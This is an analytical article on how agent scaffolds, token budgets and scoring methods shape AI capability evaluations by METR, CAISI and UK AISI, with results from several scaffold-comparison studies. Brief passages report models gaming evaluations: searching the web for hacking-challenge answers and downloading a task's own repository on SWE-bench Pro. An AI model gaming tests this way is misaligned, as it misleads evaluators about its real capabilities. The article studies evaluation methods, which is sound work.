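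At a rate of one doubling every seven months, time horizons double about ten times in six years. If better scaffolds had doubled the time horizons of the newest models, they would account for roughly a tenth of that growth, which is too little to change the long-term trend much. But time horizons double only about 1.7 times in a year, so the same gain would account for more than half of a single year's progress. Scaffold improvements therefore cast more doubt on claims of a recent speed-up than on the long-term trend.

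Even so, scaffolds are unlikely to explain all of the recent acceleration. METR revised the series in early 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. An outside analysis, also called *METR Time Horizons*, put the new growth rate at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. If better scaffolds had caused a one-off doubling within a single year, growth from the models alone would still have been fivefold that year. METR has published nothing to suggest an effect that large.

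Individual figures are less reliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the curve-fitting cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. METR could fix that by reanalysing existing results, but it would have to rerun a model to discover that a poorly chosen agent had lowered its score by 20%.

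Running different models on different agents also makes it harder to explain why newer models improved. Kwa and colleagues examined failed runs and found that GPT-4 had repeated a failed action in 12 of 31, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. They treat this as evidence that models have become better at adapting to their mistakes. But GPT-4 ran on Modular and o1 on Triframe, where the raters can reject a command that has just failed. The change of model probably explains much of the difference, but this comparison can't separate its effect from the scaffold's.

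Using the old agent for the whole series would have avoided these problems, but it would have caused a worse one by showing a sharp drop in capability at o1-preview that never happened. METR instead measures roughly what each model could do with a reasonable scaffold of its time, which is closer to what people want to know about risk. METR could measure how much the scaffolds contributed by running a few old and new models on each of Modular, Triframe and ReAct and publishing all the results. Hawk is built to run such comparisons, but each pairing takes about 1,000 runs, so even three models on three agents would take about 9,000.

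## How do evaluators use one agent to compare many models?

Unlike METR, CAISI runs every model on the same scaffold, because it mainly wants to measure how far Chinese models trail American ones.

### The case for a fixed scaffold

If evaluators run two models with the same scaffold, tools and budget, a better prompt or an extra attempt can't explain the gap between their scores, although the scaffold may still suit one model better.

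A fixed scaffold also makes results easier to repeat. Inspect's react() is public, so another group can run the same loop on the same model. Repeating a tuned result requires the tuned scaffold, and judging whether the tuning was fair also requires a record of what the evaluator tried.

Evaluators can also add a new model to an old series without rerunning the rest. In December 2025 CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, next to those of six models from its September report on DeepSeek. It concluded that the new model was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI had expanded its test of political censorship since September, so it warned that those scores weren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, and results would need the same warning if the scaffold had changed.

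Comparisons between developers can be unfair if an evaluator spends more time tuning the scaffold for one developer's model than for another's, because some of the gap between their scores may come from the extra tuning. METR spent four days improving the scaffold for o1-preview. It spent about one workday on each of several DeepSeek and Qwen models that it ran on Triframe, and it acknowledged that other scaffolds might work much better.

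A fixed scaffold matters more when the evaluator's own government cares which models do best. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced the September 2025 report, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Fixing the scaffold gives CAISI's staff one fewer way to favour American models, knowingly or not, although they still choose the scaffold and the benchmarks.

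### DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same agent

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It used the ReAct agent on the three agentic benchmarks, with a budget of one million weighted tokens for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified.

These are some of the results. CAISI gives agent settings only for the first three benchmarks.

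| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |

Using the same scaffold for every model makes some explanations for score differences less likely. DeepSeek V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 on PortBench. Both benchmarks test programming and ran on the same agent, so the agent is probably not the main reason one gap is larger. A more likely reason is that SWE-Bench Verified is public, and models may have seen its solutions in training, while CAISI keeps PortBench private. DeepSeek V4 also trailed by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, so trouble with the ReAct loop doesn't fully explain its weakness.

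In DeepSeek's own evaluations, V4 performed about as well as models released two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of benchmarks, and says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results.

The fixed scaffold is less useful for comparing CAISI's scores with anyone else's. CAISI suspects that its system prompt, scaffold and token budget lower its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, but it doesn't estimate how much each contributes. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports that used different scaffolds and whose scores on this benchmark differed by about ten points for nominally the same model. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4, so anyone who took one model's score from CAISI and the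 other's from elsewhere could easily get the ranking wrong.

### Weighted tokens

Because the scaffold resends the whole conversation on every turn, a budget that counted every token equally would mostly measure repetition. CAISI therefore gives different kinds of token different weights. The DeepSeek V4 evaluation refers readers to the September 2025 report for the definition, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) spells it out:

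weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens

Unique input presumably counts each piece of text once, even if the scaffold resends it. If so, reading text for the first time costs 25% as much as writing it, and each rereading costs 2% as much as writing it.

Suppose an agent takes 100 turns, and on each turn the model writes 500 tokens and a tool returns 1,500. By the end, the conversation is 200,000 tokens long. The model has written 50,000 tokens and has read about 10 million across all 100 calls. The weighted total is 50,000 + 46,000 + 200,000, or about 296,000 tokens, which is less than a third of CAISI's larger budget.

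CAISI's limit of one million tokens is therefore not necessarily stricter than the 16 million that METR allowed GPT-5. If METR counted every token each time the model processed it, the hypothetical run would have used over 60% of METR's limit but only 30% of CAISI's.

The weights resemble the prices that AI companies charge. For GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI charged 17% of the output price for new input and 1.7% for input it had already stored. Models with equal budgets in weighted tokens therefore have roughly equal budgets in computing cost, at least if their prices are similar. *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the high cost of agentic tasks comes more from input than from output, so a budget that ignored input would miss most of the expense.

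Equal budgets still don't affect all models equally. A model that reasons at length before each command gets fewer turns than a terse one, because its reasoning counts in full against the budget. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so the same file can use up more of one model's budget than another's.

### From task results to one score

CAISI combines the benchmarks using an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together, from the full table of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as questions. In its version, model *i* has a capability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

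pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Its chance rises towards 100% on easier tasks and falls towards zero on harder ones.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which equal e to the power of θᵢ − δⱼ. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in capability. The method assumes that this ratio is the same for every task, whether a maths problem or a hacking challenge.

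Evaluators don't have to run every model on the same tests, because the fit also estimates how hard each task is. CAISI fitted 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older benchmarks that link new models to their predecessors. It weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. CAISI also used the method to estimate DeepSeek V4's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond from the challenges it had run.

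CAISI reports models' capabilities on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800 ± 28 (95% confidence intervals). The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times DeepSeek V4's odds on any given task (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance, and if DeepSeek V4 has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 has about 61%.

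If the two errors are independent, the uncertainty on the gap is about 40 points. The odds ratio would then be roughly 11 to 18.

### How far a scaffold could move the gap

CAISI's capability score describes an agent (a model plus its scaffold), since each model attempts the agentic tasks through a scaffold. *Agent Psychometrics* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a method that treats an agent's ability as the sum of a model part and a scaffold part. If abilities do add up this way, the case for a fixed scaffold is very strong, because the scaffold contributes the same amount to two models' scores and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

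But scaffolds can also suit some models better than others, as METR found with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. This adds a third part, the fit between model and scaffold, which does not cancel when evaluators compare models on the same scaffold.

Suppose another scaffold raised DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a task by 50% and left GPT-5.5's unchanged. DeepSeek V4's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond would rise from 32% to about 41%. On CAISI's scale, it would gain 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points, which would cut the gap between the two models from 460 points to 390 and the ratio of their odds from 14 to about 9. That shift is well outside the stated ± 28, which takes the scaffold as given. More tasks or runs would narrow that range but wouldn't show whether the scaffold suited DeepSeek V4 badly.

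This calculation assumes that the scaffold affects every task, but only two of the five domains used an agent. If every domain counted equally towards the score, the shift would be about 28 points. The actual shift would probably be somewhat larger, because all four models scored at least 90% on every maths test, so those tests barely separate them.

Even the full 70 points would not overturn CAISI's main finding, because DeepSeek V4's lag would shrink only from eight months to six or seven. DeepSeek V4 was about level with GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier, and the American frontier rose by roughly 460 points in that time. At that pace, 70 points is a little over a month of progress, or about two months at the slower pace before February 2026.

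A change of scaffold could plausibly reverse the order of models with similar scores. For example, GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 ± 46, only 51 points below DeepSeek V4.

### Exceptions in the GLM-5.2 evaluation

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so anyone can download it. CAISI evaluated it in July 2026 with the same agent and budgets that it used for DeepSeek V4, and found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old. But CAISI didn't treat every model or every test alike, and it describes several differences in the setup appendix and the notes on individual benchmarks.

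The most important exception is a custom prompt from Z.ai that CAISI used for the maths tests, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on one of the tests, SMT 2025, and ranked second of the five models in CAISI's table, but a drop of 5–10% would have put it last.

CAISI doesn't say whether the other models got this prompt. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 probably didn't, because their maths scores match, after rounding, the ones CAISI published in May, before Z.ai had released GLM-5.2. If so, the table compares GLM-5.2 with its developer's preferred prompt to two models without that prompt. GPT-5.5 still came first on two of the three maths tests, so it's hard to call the comparison unfair to the American model. But it shows how much a few lines of formatting instructions can change a score, even on tests without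 tools.

Other differences came from how CAISI ran the models. It ran GLM-5.2 with the settings recommended by its developer, Z.ai, including the system prompt and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the replies are. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers and reached the American ones through cloud services. For GLM-5.2, it used a version compressed to lower numerical precision, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks to check that this setup hadn't hurt the model's performance.

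CAISI also ran Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their system-level safeguards, the safety filters that public users can't remove. This makes the comparison with GLM-5.2 fairer, because anyone who runs that model on their own computers faces no such filters. All the models kept any tendency to refuse that they had learned in training.

CAISI changed the agent itself for one test, ExploitBench, in which a model must build attacks on known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. It adjusted Inspect's ReAct agent to match the benchmark's public version closely, and replaced the token budget with a limit of 300 messages. This treats the models alike, but CAISI's overall cyber score therefore combines results from more than one version of the agent.

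Several of these exceptions seem justified. A model with the wrong temperature or a missing system prompt may do badly for reasons unrelated to its ability, so using identical settings could make the comparison worse. CAISI holds the scaffold and the budget fixed on most agentic tests and follows developers' recommendations for much of the rest.

### "The Last Ones" and the test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model. One test used "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks) with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database.

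The attack has 32 steps. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), they fall into nine milestones and include scouting the network, stealing passwords, moving from machine to machine and working out how unfamiliar software operates. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The range is easier to attack than a real company's network in some ways. It has no defenders, triggering a security alert carries no penalty, and its designers made sure a route to the database exists.

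Each model had up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable models completed it in six and seven of ten attempts in earlier tests. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

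UK AISI / CAISI (2026) do not name the agent that produced these results. The original evaluation on this range used a ReAct-style agent with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools, and compaction to keep long runs going. The Kimi test probably used something similar, but the published account does not confirm this. Compaction happens repeatedly on runs this long, and if it drops a password, the agent could be unable to complete any later step.

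The 100-million-token limit is also less generous than it looks. It is probably a few times CAISI's usual limit, and nowhere near a hundred times. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the cost of a full run with DeepSeek V4 at $1.19. In May, CAISI had listed a price of $1.74 per million tokens of new input to the same model. Nearly all of the 100 million tokens must be old text that the model rereads, which is billed at a steep discount. Under CAISI's weighting, that rereading would count as about two million tokens, plus something for the new text.

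One complete attack shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, whichever agent it used. The difference between 17 and 28.5 steps is harder to interpret. UK AISI cautions that a model may stall on the range because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going, and a scaffold can help with the second problem. UK AISI also did no model-specific tuning for the open-weight models in its comparison, so it expects that it slightly underestimated them.

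Different evaluators still get similar results. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks and about seven months behind on ranges. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate index from the research group Epoch AI and estimates a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. A badly chosen scaffold is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

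Kimi K3's position on CAISI's overall cyber scale is much less certain, because it rests only on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench. Scores on that benchmark are also hard to compare, even between two reports from the same institute. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% in its own evaluation, with a standard error of 0.9, and UK AISI / CAISI scored it at 24% later that month. A different scoring rule, a different agent or a fresh set of runs could explain the difference, but the institutes do not mention it.

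### What a report has to disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask evaluators who report an agent run to give the scaffold's name and exact version, the system prompt, the list of tools, the rule for stopping, and a permanent identifier for the computer environment. They also ask which model the evaluator used and on what date, because companies sometimes change the model offered under a given name.

They then checked twelve well-known benchmark papers, eight of them about agents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent papers averaged 0.38 for disclosure. None fully specified the scaffold and environment, and none reported the cost of running the models. This was a pilot in which one person scored each paper, and a low score doesn't mean the experiment was bad.

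Neither of the institutes' two evaluations from July 2026 would get full marks either:

| | CAISI on GLM-5.2 | UK AISI / CAISI on Kimi K3, "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Inspect's ReAct agent | Undisclosed |
| Scaffold version | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Tools | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Budget | 500,000 or one million weighted tokens, with the weights | 100 million tokens |
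| Independent runs per task | Undisclosed | Ten |
| Treatment of long conversations | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| System-level safeguards | Off for American models | Off for American models |

A report that names only "Inspect's ReAct agent" leaves out how many times the model may submit an answer, whether the scaffold retries refusals, and which release the evaluator installed. The report should also state whether the model had internet access, because CAISI has caught models searching the web for the answers to hacking challenges. It should list any exception made for a particular model, as CAISI did with the maths prompt, and specify which other models got the same treatment.

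Institutes have good reasons to keep some material private, since a published hacking task soon becomes useless as a test, but they can keep tasks secret and still disclose the agent. NIST suggests that evaluators who can't share transcripts could publish their run configurations and explain how they checked the transcripts for problems. For a prompt that has to stay secret, Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept a hash, a short code computed from the prompt that changes if anyone edits the text. An outsider could then confirm that two models had received the same prompt without reading it.

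## How much does a score change when the scaffold changes?

Changing only the scaffold can move a model's score by less than one percentage point or by more than 25. The small differences mostly come from comparing capable general-purpose scaffolds, while the large ones tend to come from comparisons in which one scaffold had different tools, was built for the task, or worked badly with the model. Even among good scaffolds, differences of five to ten points are common, enough to reverse the ranking of closely matched models.

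### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, which picks each action from several proposals. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and reported the results in February 2026.

Claude Code and Codex seemed likely to score higher than METR's scaffolds. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, but with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can also start subagents to search code or plan the next steps. Both have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks, and each developer has optimised its product for its own models.

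METR ran both products in Inspect, using Meridian Labs' packages. It added messages showing how many tokens were left, and retries for requests that timed out. It then read transcripts from tasks where the products had done much worse than its own scaffolds. In some cases the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs. It describes this check only for tasks where the products did badly, so any resulting bias probably favours the products.

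Neither Claude Code nor Codex was significantly better or worse than the METR scaffold it was compared with. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

A bootstrap sample is a simulated repeat of an experiment. In the simplest version, the analyst draws tasks at random from the original set until the new set is the same size. Some tasks can be drawn more than once and others not at all. The analyst then recalculates both agents' time horizons on the new set and repeats the process many times. If the same agent has the longer horizon nearly every time, its lead doesn't depend much on which tasks happened to be in the original set.

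At the usual 5% threshold, a difference is significant if one agent wins more than 97.5% of the samples. Claude Code won 50.7%, which isn't evidence that either agent is better. Codex won 14.5%, which puts its time horizon about one standard error below Triframe's if the differences roughly follow a bell curve. That is weak evidence that GPT-5 does worse in Codex than in Triframe.

Neither percentage measures the size of the difference. Claude Code would win about half the samples if the agents were equally good and METR had run thousands of tasks, but it could also do so if METR had run only five and the results were mostly noise. To show that the agents are equally good, METR would need a narrow confidence interval around the ratio of their time horizons, and it reports no such interval. If the standard error of that ratio were 20%, for example, a result of "no difference" would be compatible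 with a time horizon anywhere from a third shorter to almost 50% longer in Claude Code.

METR's intervals for single models are wide. It estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both scaffolds similarly, so a comparison between scaffolds should be more precise, though probably not enough to rule out a difference of 20% or 30%. METR concludes only that the products don't make a huge difference.

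The products might also have needed more tokens. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million and GPT-5 had 16 million, whichever scaffold they used. When METR plotted performance against tokens used, the performance of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the end of its budget. METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

Some transcripts show habits that suit a supervised assistant better than an agent working alone, such as GPT-5's offers of further help in Codex. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suspects the model was reluctant to uncheck items on its list. In several runs of a task that limited queries to a function, Opus 4.5 used most of its queries in an automated script that didn't print the results. METR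 doesn't report how often such mistakes occurred or whether they were rarer in its own scaffolds.

METR gives other reasons the products might do better than they did in its test. Its versions of them were "still rough around the edges", and it thinks a prompt telling the agents not to give up early could help moderately. METR also didn't use OpenAI's version of GPT-5 made for Codex, because it wanted a direct comparison with Triframe, but it doubts that this version would more than double the time horizon. In 2025 it had also tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 in Claude Code and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, and had seen no major improvement over its own scaffolds.

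### Does METR understate progress?

In April 2026, critics argued that METR's time horizons understated progress because METR didn't use developers' own agents. They said that much of the practical improvement during 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR ran every model in Inspect, a proprietary scaffold that was almost certainly worse.

Inspect is an open-source framework, not a scaffold. METR had run both Claude Code and Codex inside it. METR staff replied that they had tested both, and other published scaffolds before that. The critics corrected their post after a reader pointed out the test of Claude Code and Codex.

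The reply refutes the claim that METR had never tried the products, but METR's February test covered only two models, and the critics were also interested in newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.6. Programmers could also be right that Claude Code transformed their work even if it doesn't lengthen time horizons, because they can correct the agent halfway through, while METR's tasks allow no human help.

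A result with Opus 4.5 itself gives the critics some support. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a set of long programming tasks, the model scored 45.9% in SEAL, a standard scaffold, and 55.4% in Claude Code.

This may not contradict METR's result. The improvement multiplies the odds of success by about 1.46. If an agent's odds of success halve each time the length of the task doubles, its odds on any task equal its time horizon divided by the task's length. Multiplying the odds by 1.46 would then also multiply the time horizon by 1.46. METR's test could have missed an increase of that size, especially if the true effect on its tasks was a little smaller.

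Some of the improvement on SWE-bench Pro could also come from cheating, because the tasks come from public software projects whose fixes are online. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 downloaded the task's own repository in 25 of 642 runs when the network was open. A scaffold with good web tools makes such lookups easier. It is unclear whether this affected the Opus 4.5 comparison.

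### Larger differences on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that can require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Each model had three attempts per scaffold at each of 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

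All three scaffolds ran in Inspect:

- The ReAct agent was the standard one for GAIA in Inspect's companion package of benchmarks.
- In Planner-Actor-Rater, the model writes a plan, carries it out, and then checks the answer and can send it back for more work. Starace based it loosely on Triframe, but it doesn't choose between candidate actions.
- In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without using tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt.

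These are the Level 2 scores, with technical errors counted as failures. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 6 to 10 points either side.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

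The largest difference Starace reports is for Opus 4.7, which scored 28 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater than with ReAct, with an interval from 21 to 36. That figure leaves out runs affected by an error in Anthropic's service, which occurred in 43 of the 258 Opus runs with Planner-Actor-Rater and none with ReAct. If those runs are counted as failures, the difference is 14 points. The error occurred when the model fetched web pages, so it may have affected harder questions more often, and leaving out those runs may inflate Planner-Actor-Rater's score. The true difference is probably between 14 and 28 points.

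Starace had registered four predictions before collecting the data:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| For at least one model, the best and worst scaffolds differ by at least 10 points at Level 1 | Held, with a 23-point difference for Haiku |
| The strongest models depend less on the scaffold | Failed overall. Without the faulty runs, it held among Claude models at Level 1, but Opus had the largest difference at Level 2 |
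| Planner-Actor-Rater beats ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1 | Mostly held for Claude models. The Level 2 advantage was unclear for Gemini and GPT-5.5 |
| Planner-then-executor has a particular advantage on questions with attached documents | Failed, though only 16 questions had such documents |

The ReAct agent had different tools, which weakens these results as evidence about scaffold design. It had a web browser to operate step by step, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. ReAct made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt at Level 2, compared with 9 for Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. Some of the extra calls may come from the browser rather than the loop. Starace acknowledges that any comparison with ReAct mixes the effects of the two.

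Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to control costs, although the original plan was to use it. A separate planning step probably helps more when a model can't reason at length before acting, so evaluators who leave reasoning on may benefit less from it.

The comparison between Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor is cleaner because both scaffolds had the same tools. Haiku scored 20 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater, and Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The other three models' scores differed by only 2 to 4 points between the two scaffolds.

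### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and its reanalysis

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. On two of the benchmarks, it compared a general-purpose scaffold with one built for the benchmark, using 12 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

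If the scaffolds were equally good and the comparisons independent, the specialised one would win at least 9 of 12 about 7% of the time and at least 11 of 12 about 0.3% of the time. The comparisons aren't independent, because they share tasks and use related models, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than those figures imply. The general-purpose scaffold also cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so some of the difference may come from how much work each agent did.

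*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a swing of nearly 48 points between scaffolds for a single model on the leaderboard's SWE-bench tasks. A swing that large suggests one scaffold barely worked with the model. Kapoor and colleagues warn that scaffolds can fail silently and make a model look weak, and they report that an update to OpenAI's service broke several scaffolds.

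In *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard's data on 18 models. They found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy than models did, after adjusting for cost and benchmark. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold matched the general-purpose one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

That last finding doesn't mean that the choice of scaffold matters more than the choice of model. Stronger models usually cost more, so adjusting for cost removes part of their advantage. Most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so it is hard to separate a scaffold's effect from the benchmark's. Gundlach and colleagues caution that their results depend on the general-purpose scaffold they used as a baseline, and that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

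Such data can mislead. In the 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified that Bulut (2026) analyzed in *Model or Scaffold?*, 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the data mostly couldn't separate a good model from a good scaffold. When Bulut split each agent's ability into parts for the model, the scaffold and the particular pair, scaffolds seemed to account for 38% of the variation in ability.

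Bulut then kept only the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlapped. The model's share rose to 81%, and the scaffold's fell to 14%, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Models and scaffolds overlapped much more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in a computer terminal. There, the model accounted for 88% of the variation, the scaffold for 8% and the particular pairing of the two for 4%. Teams chose which models and scaffolds to submit, so these figures describe the leaderboards and don't establish cause and effect.

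The shares also depend on which models are in the sample. If a leaderboard includes both very weak and very strong models, the model will account for most of the variation even if scaffolds matter a lot among the best ones. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern when testing 19 models and five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Across the 18 models that ran in every scaffold, the best and worst models typically differed by 48 points, while a model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds typically differed by 8. Among the top five models, the typical differences were 8 points between models and 10 between scaffolds.

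An evaluator can mostly ignore the scaffold when comparing a leading model with one from three years ago, but when comparing this month's leading models, the choice of scaffold can affect scores as much as the choice of model.

### When the ranking depends on the scaffold

A change of scaffold can reverse the order of two models only when there is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the scaffold depends on the model. Koc and colleagues' results for two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, are a real example:

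| | Codex | Claude Code | Effect of moving to Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7% | 55.4% | −9.3 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% | 63.0% | +3.0 points |
| Astra's lead | +4.7 points | −7.6 points | −12.3 points |

An evaluator who used only Codex would conclude that Astra was better, and one who used only Claude Code would conclude the opposite. Each comparison would be fair in the sense that both models had the same scaffold. Without an interaction between model and scaffold, switching scaffolds would have changed both models' scores by the same amount and Astra's lead would have been the same in both columns, but it differed by 12.3 points.

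Each score comes from 900 attempts, nine at each of the same 100 tasks, so the attempts are not independent. Even if they were, Astra's lead in Codex would be only about two standard errors, so it could be luck. Fable's lead in Claude Code would be more than three. The interaction between model and scaffold is harder to explain by luck.

The rest of the data don't support the conclusion that models do best in their developer's own agent, though these four numbers might suggest it. Only two of the eight Anthropic and OpenAI models in the study did best in their developer's agent (Claude Code or Codex), and with five scaffolds to choose from, chance alone would produce one or two. This fits METR's finding that these products have no general advantage. Koc and colleagues include some maintainers of OpenClaw, one of the other scaffolds, but it ranked in the middle.

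METR's preliminary measurements also suggest an interaction between model and scaffold, since Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 seemed to suit different scaffolds. Such an interaction can change the gap between two models without changing their ranking. Suppose Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of five hours with ReAct and four with Triframe, while GPT-5 had two with ReAct and three with Triframe. Opus 4.5 would lead with both scaffolds, but by three hours with ReAct and one hour with Triframe.

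Other studies have found that a scaffold's effect depends on the model too. Kapoor and colleagues tested two scaffolds that operate a web browser and found that Claude models did better with one and OpenAI models with the other. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold can reverse model rankings within a benchmark. In Gundlach and colleagues' data on GAIA, two randomly chosen models had only about a 58% chance of keeping their order when the scaffold changed.

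Reversals seem to be rarer in programming. Bulut found them in only 2 of 15 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified, both between models with similar scores. But the pair effect can still matter in a close comparison. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a typical pair effect could raise an agent's success rate from 50% to about 58%.

### Why do the studies disagree?

How much a score changes probably depends partly on the type of task. A model can do most programming work through a shell, which nearly every scaffold provides, so a more elaborate scaffold may add little. Scores on questions that require web research depend more on whether the agent has a search tool, a browser or both.

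Dan and colleagues found small differences between scaffolds on programming tasks. They ran three models on 642 tasks in three scaffolds, one of which had only a shell. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for differences. Token use varied more than scores did. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in the shell-only scaffold as in the scaffold where it used the fewest.

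The best scaffold can also change with the task. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 combinations of model and scaffold on three benchmarks and found that each model's best scaffold depended on the benchmark. It counted only one run per task and didn't fully match the budgets, so some of these changes may be noise. But they are a reason not to assume that METR's result for software tasks holds for, say, biology research.

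Newer models may also depend less on the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published SWE-bench scores for the same models in different scaffolds. GPT-4o ranged from 23% to 39% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 34% to 54%, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73% to 78%.

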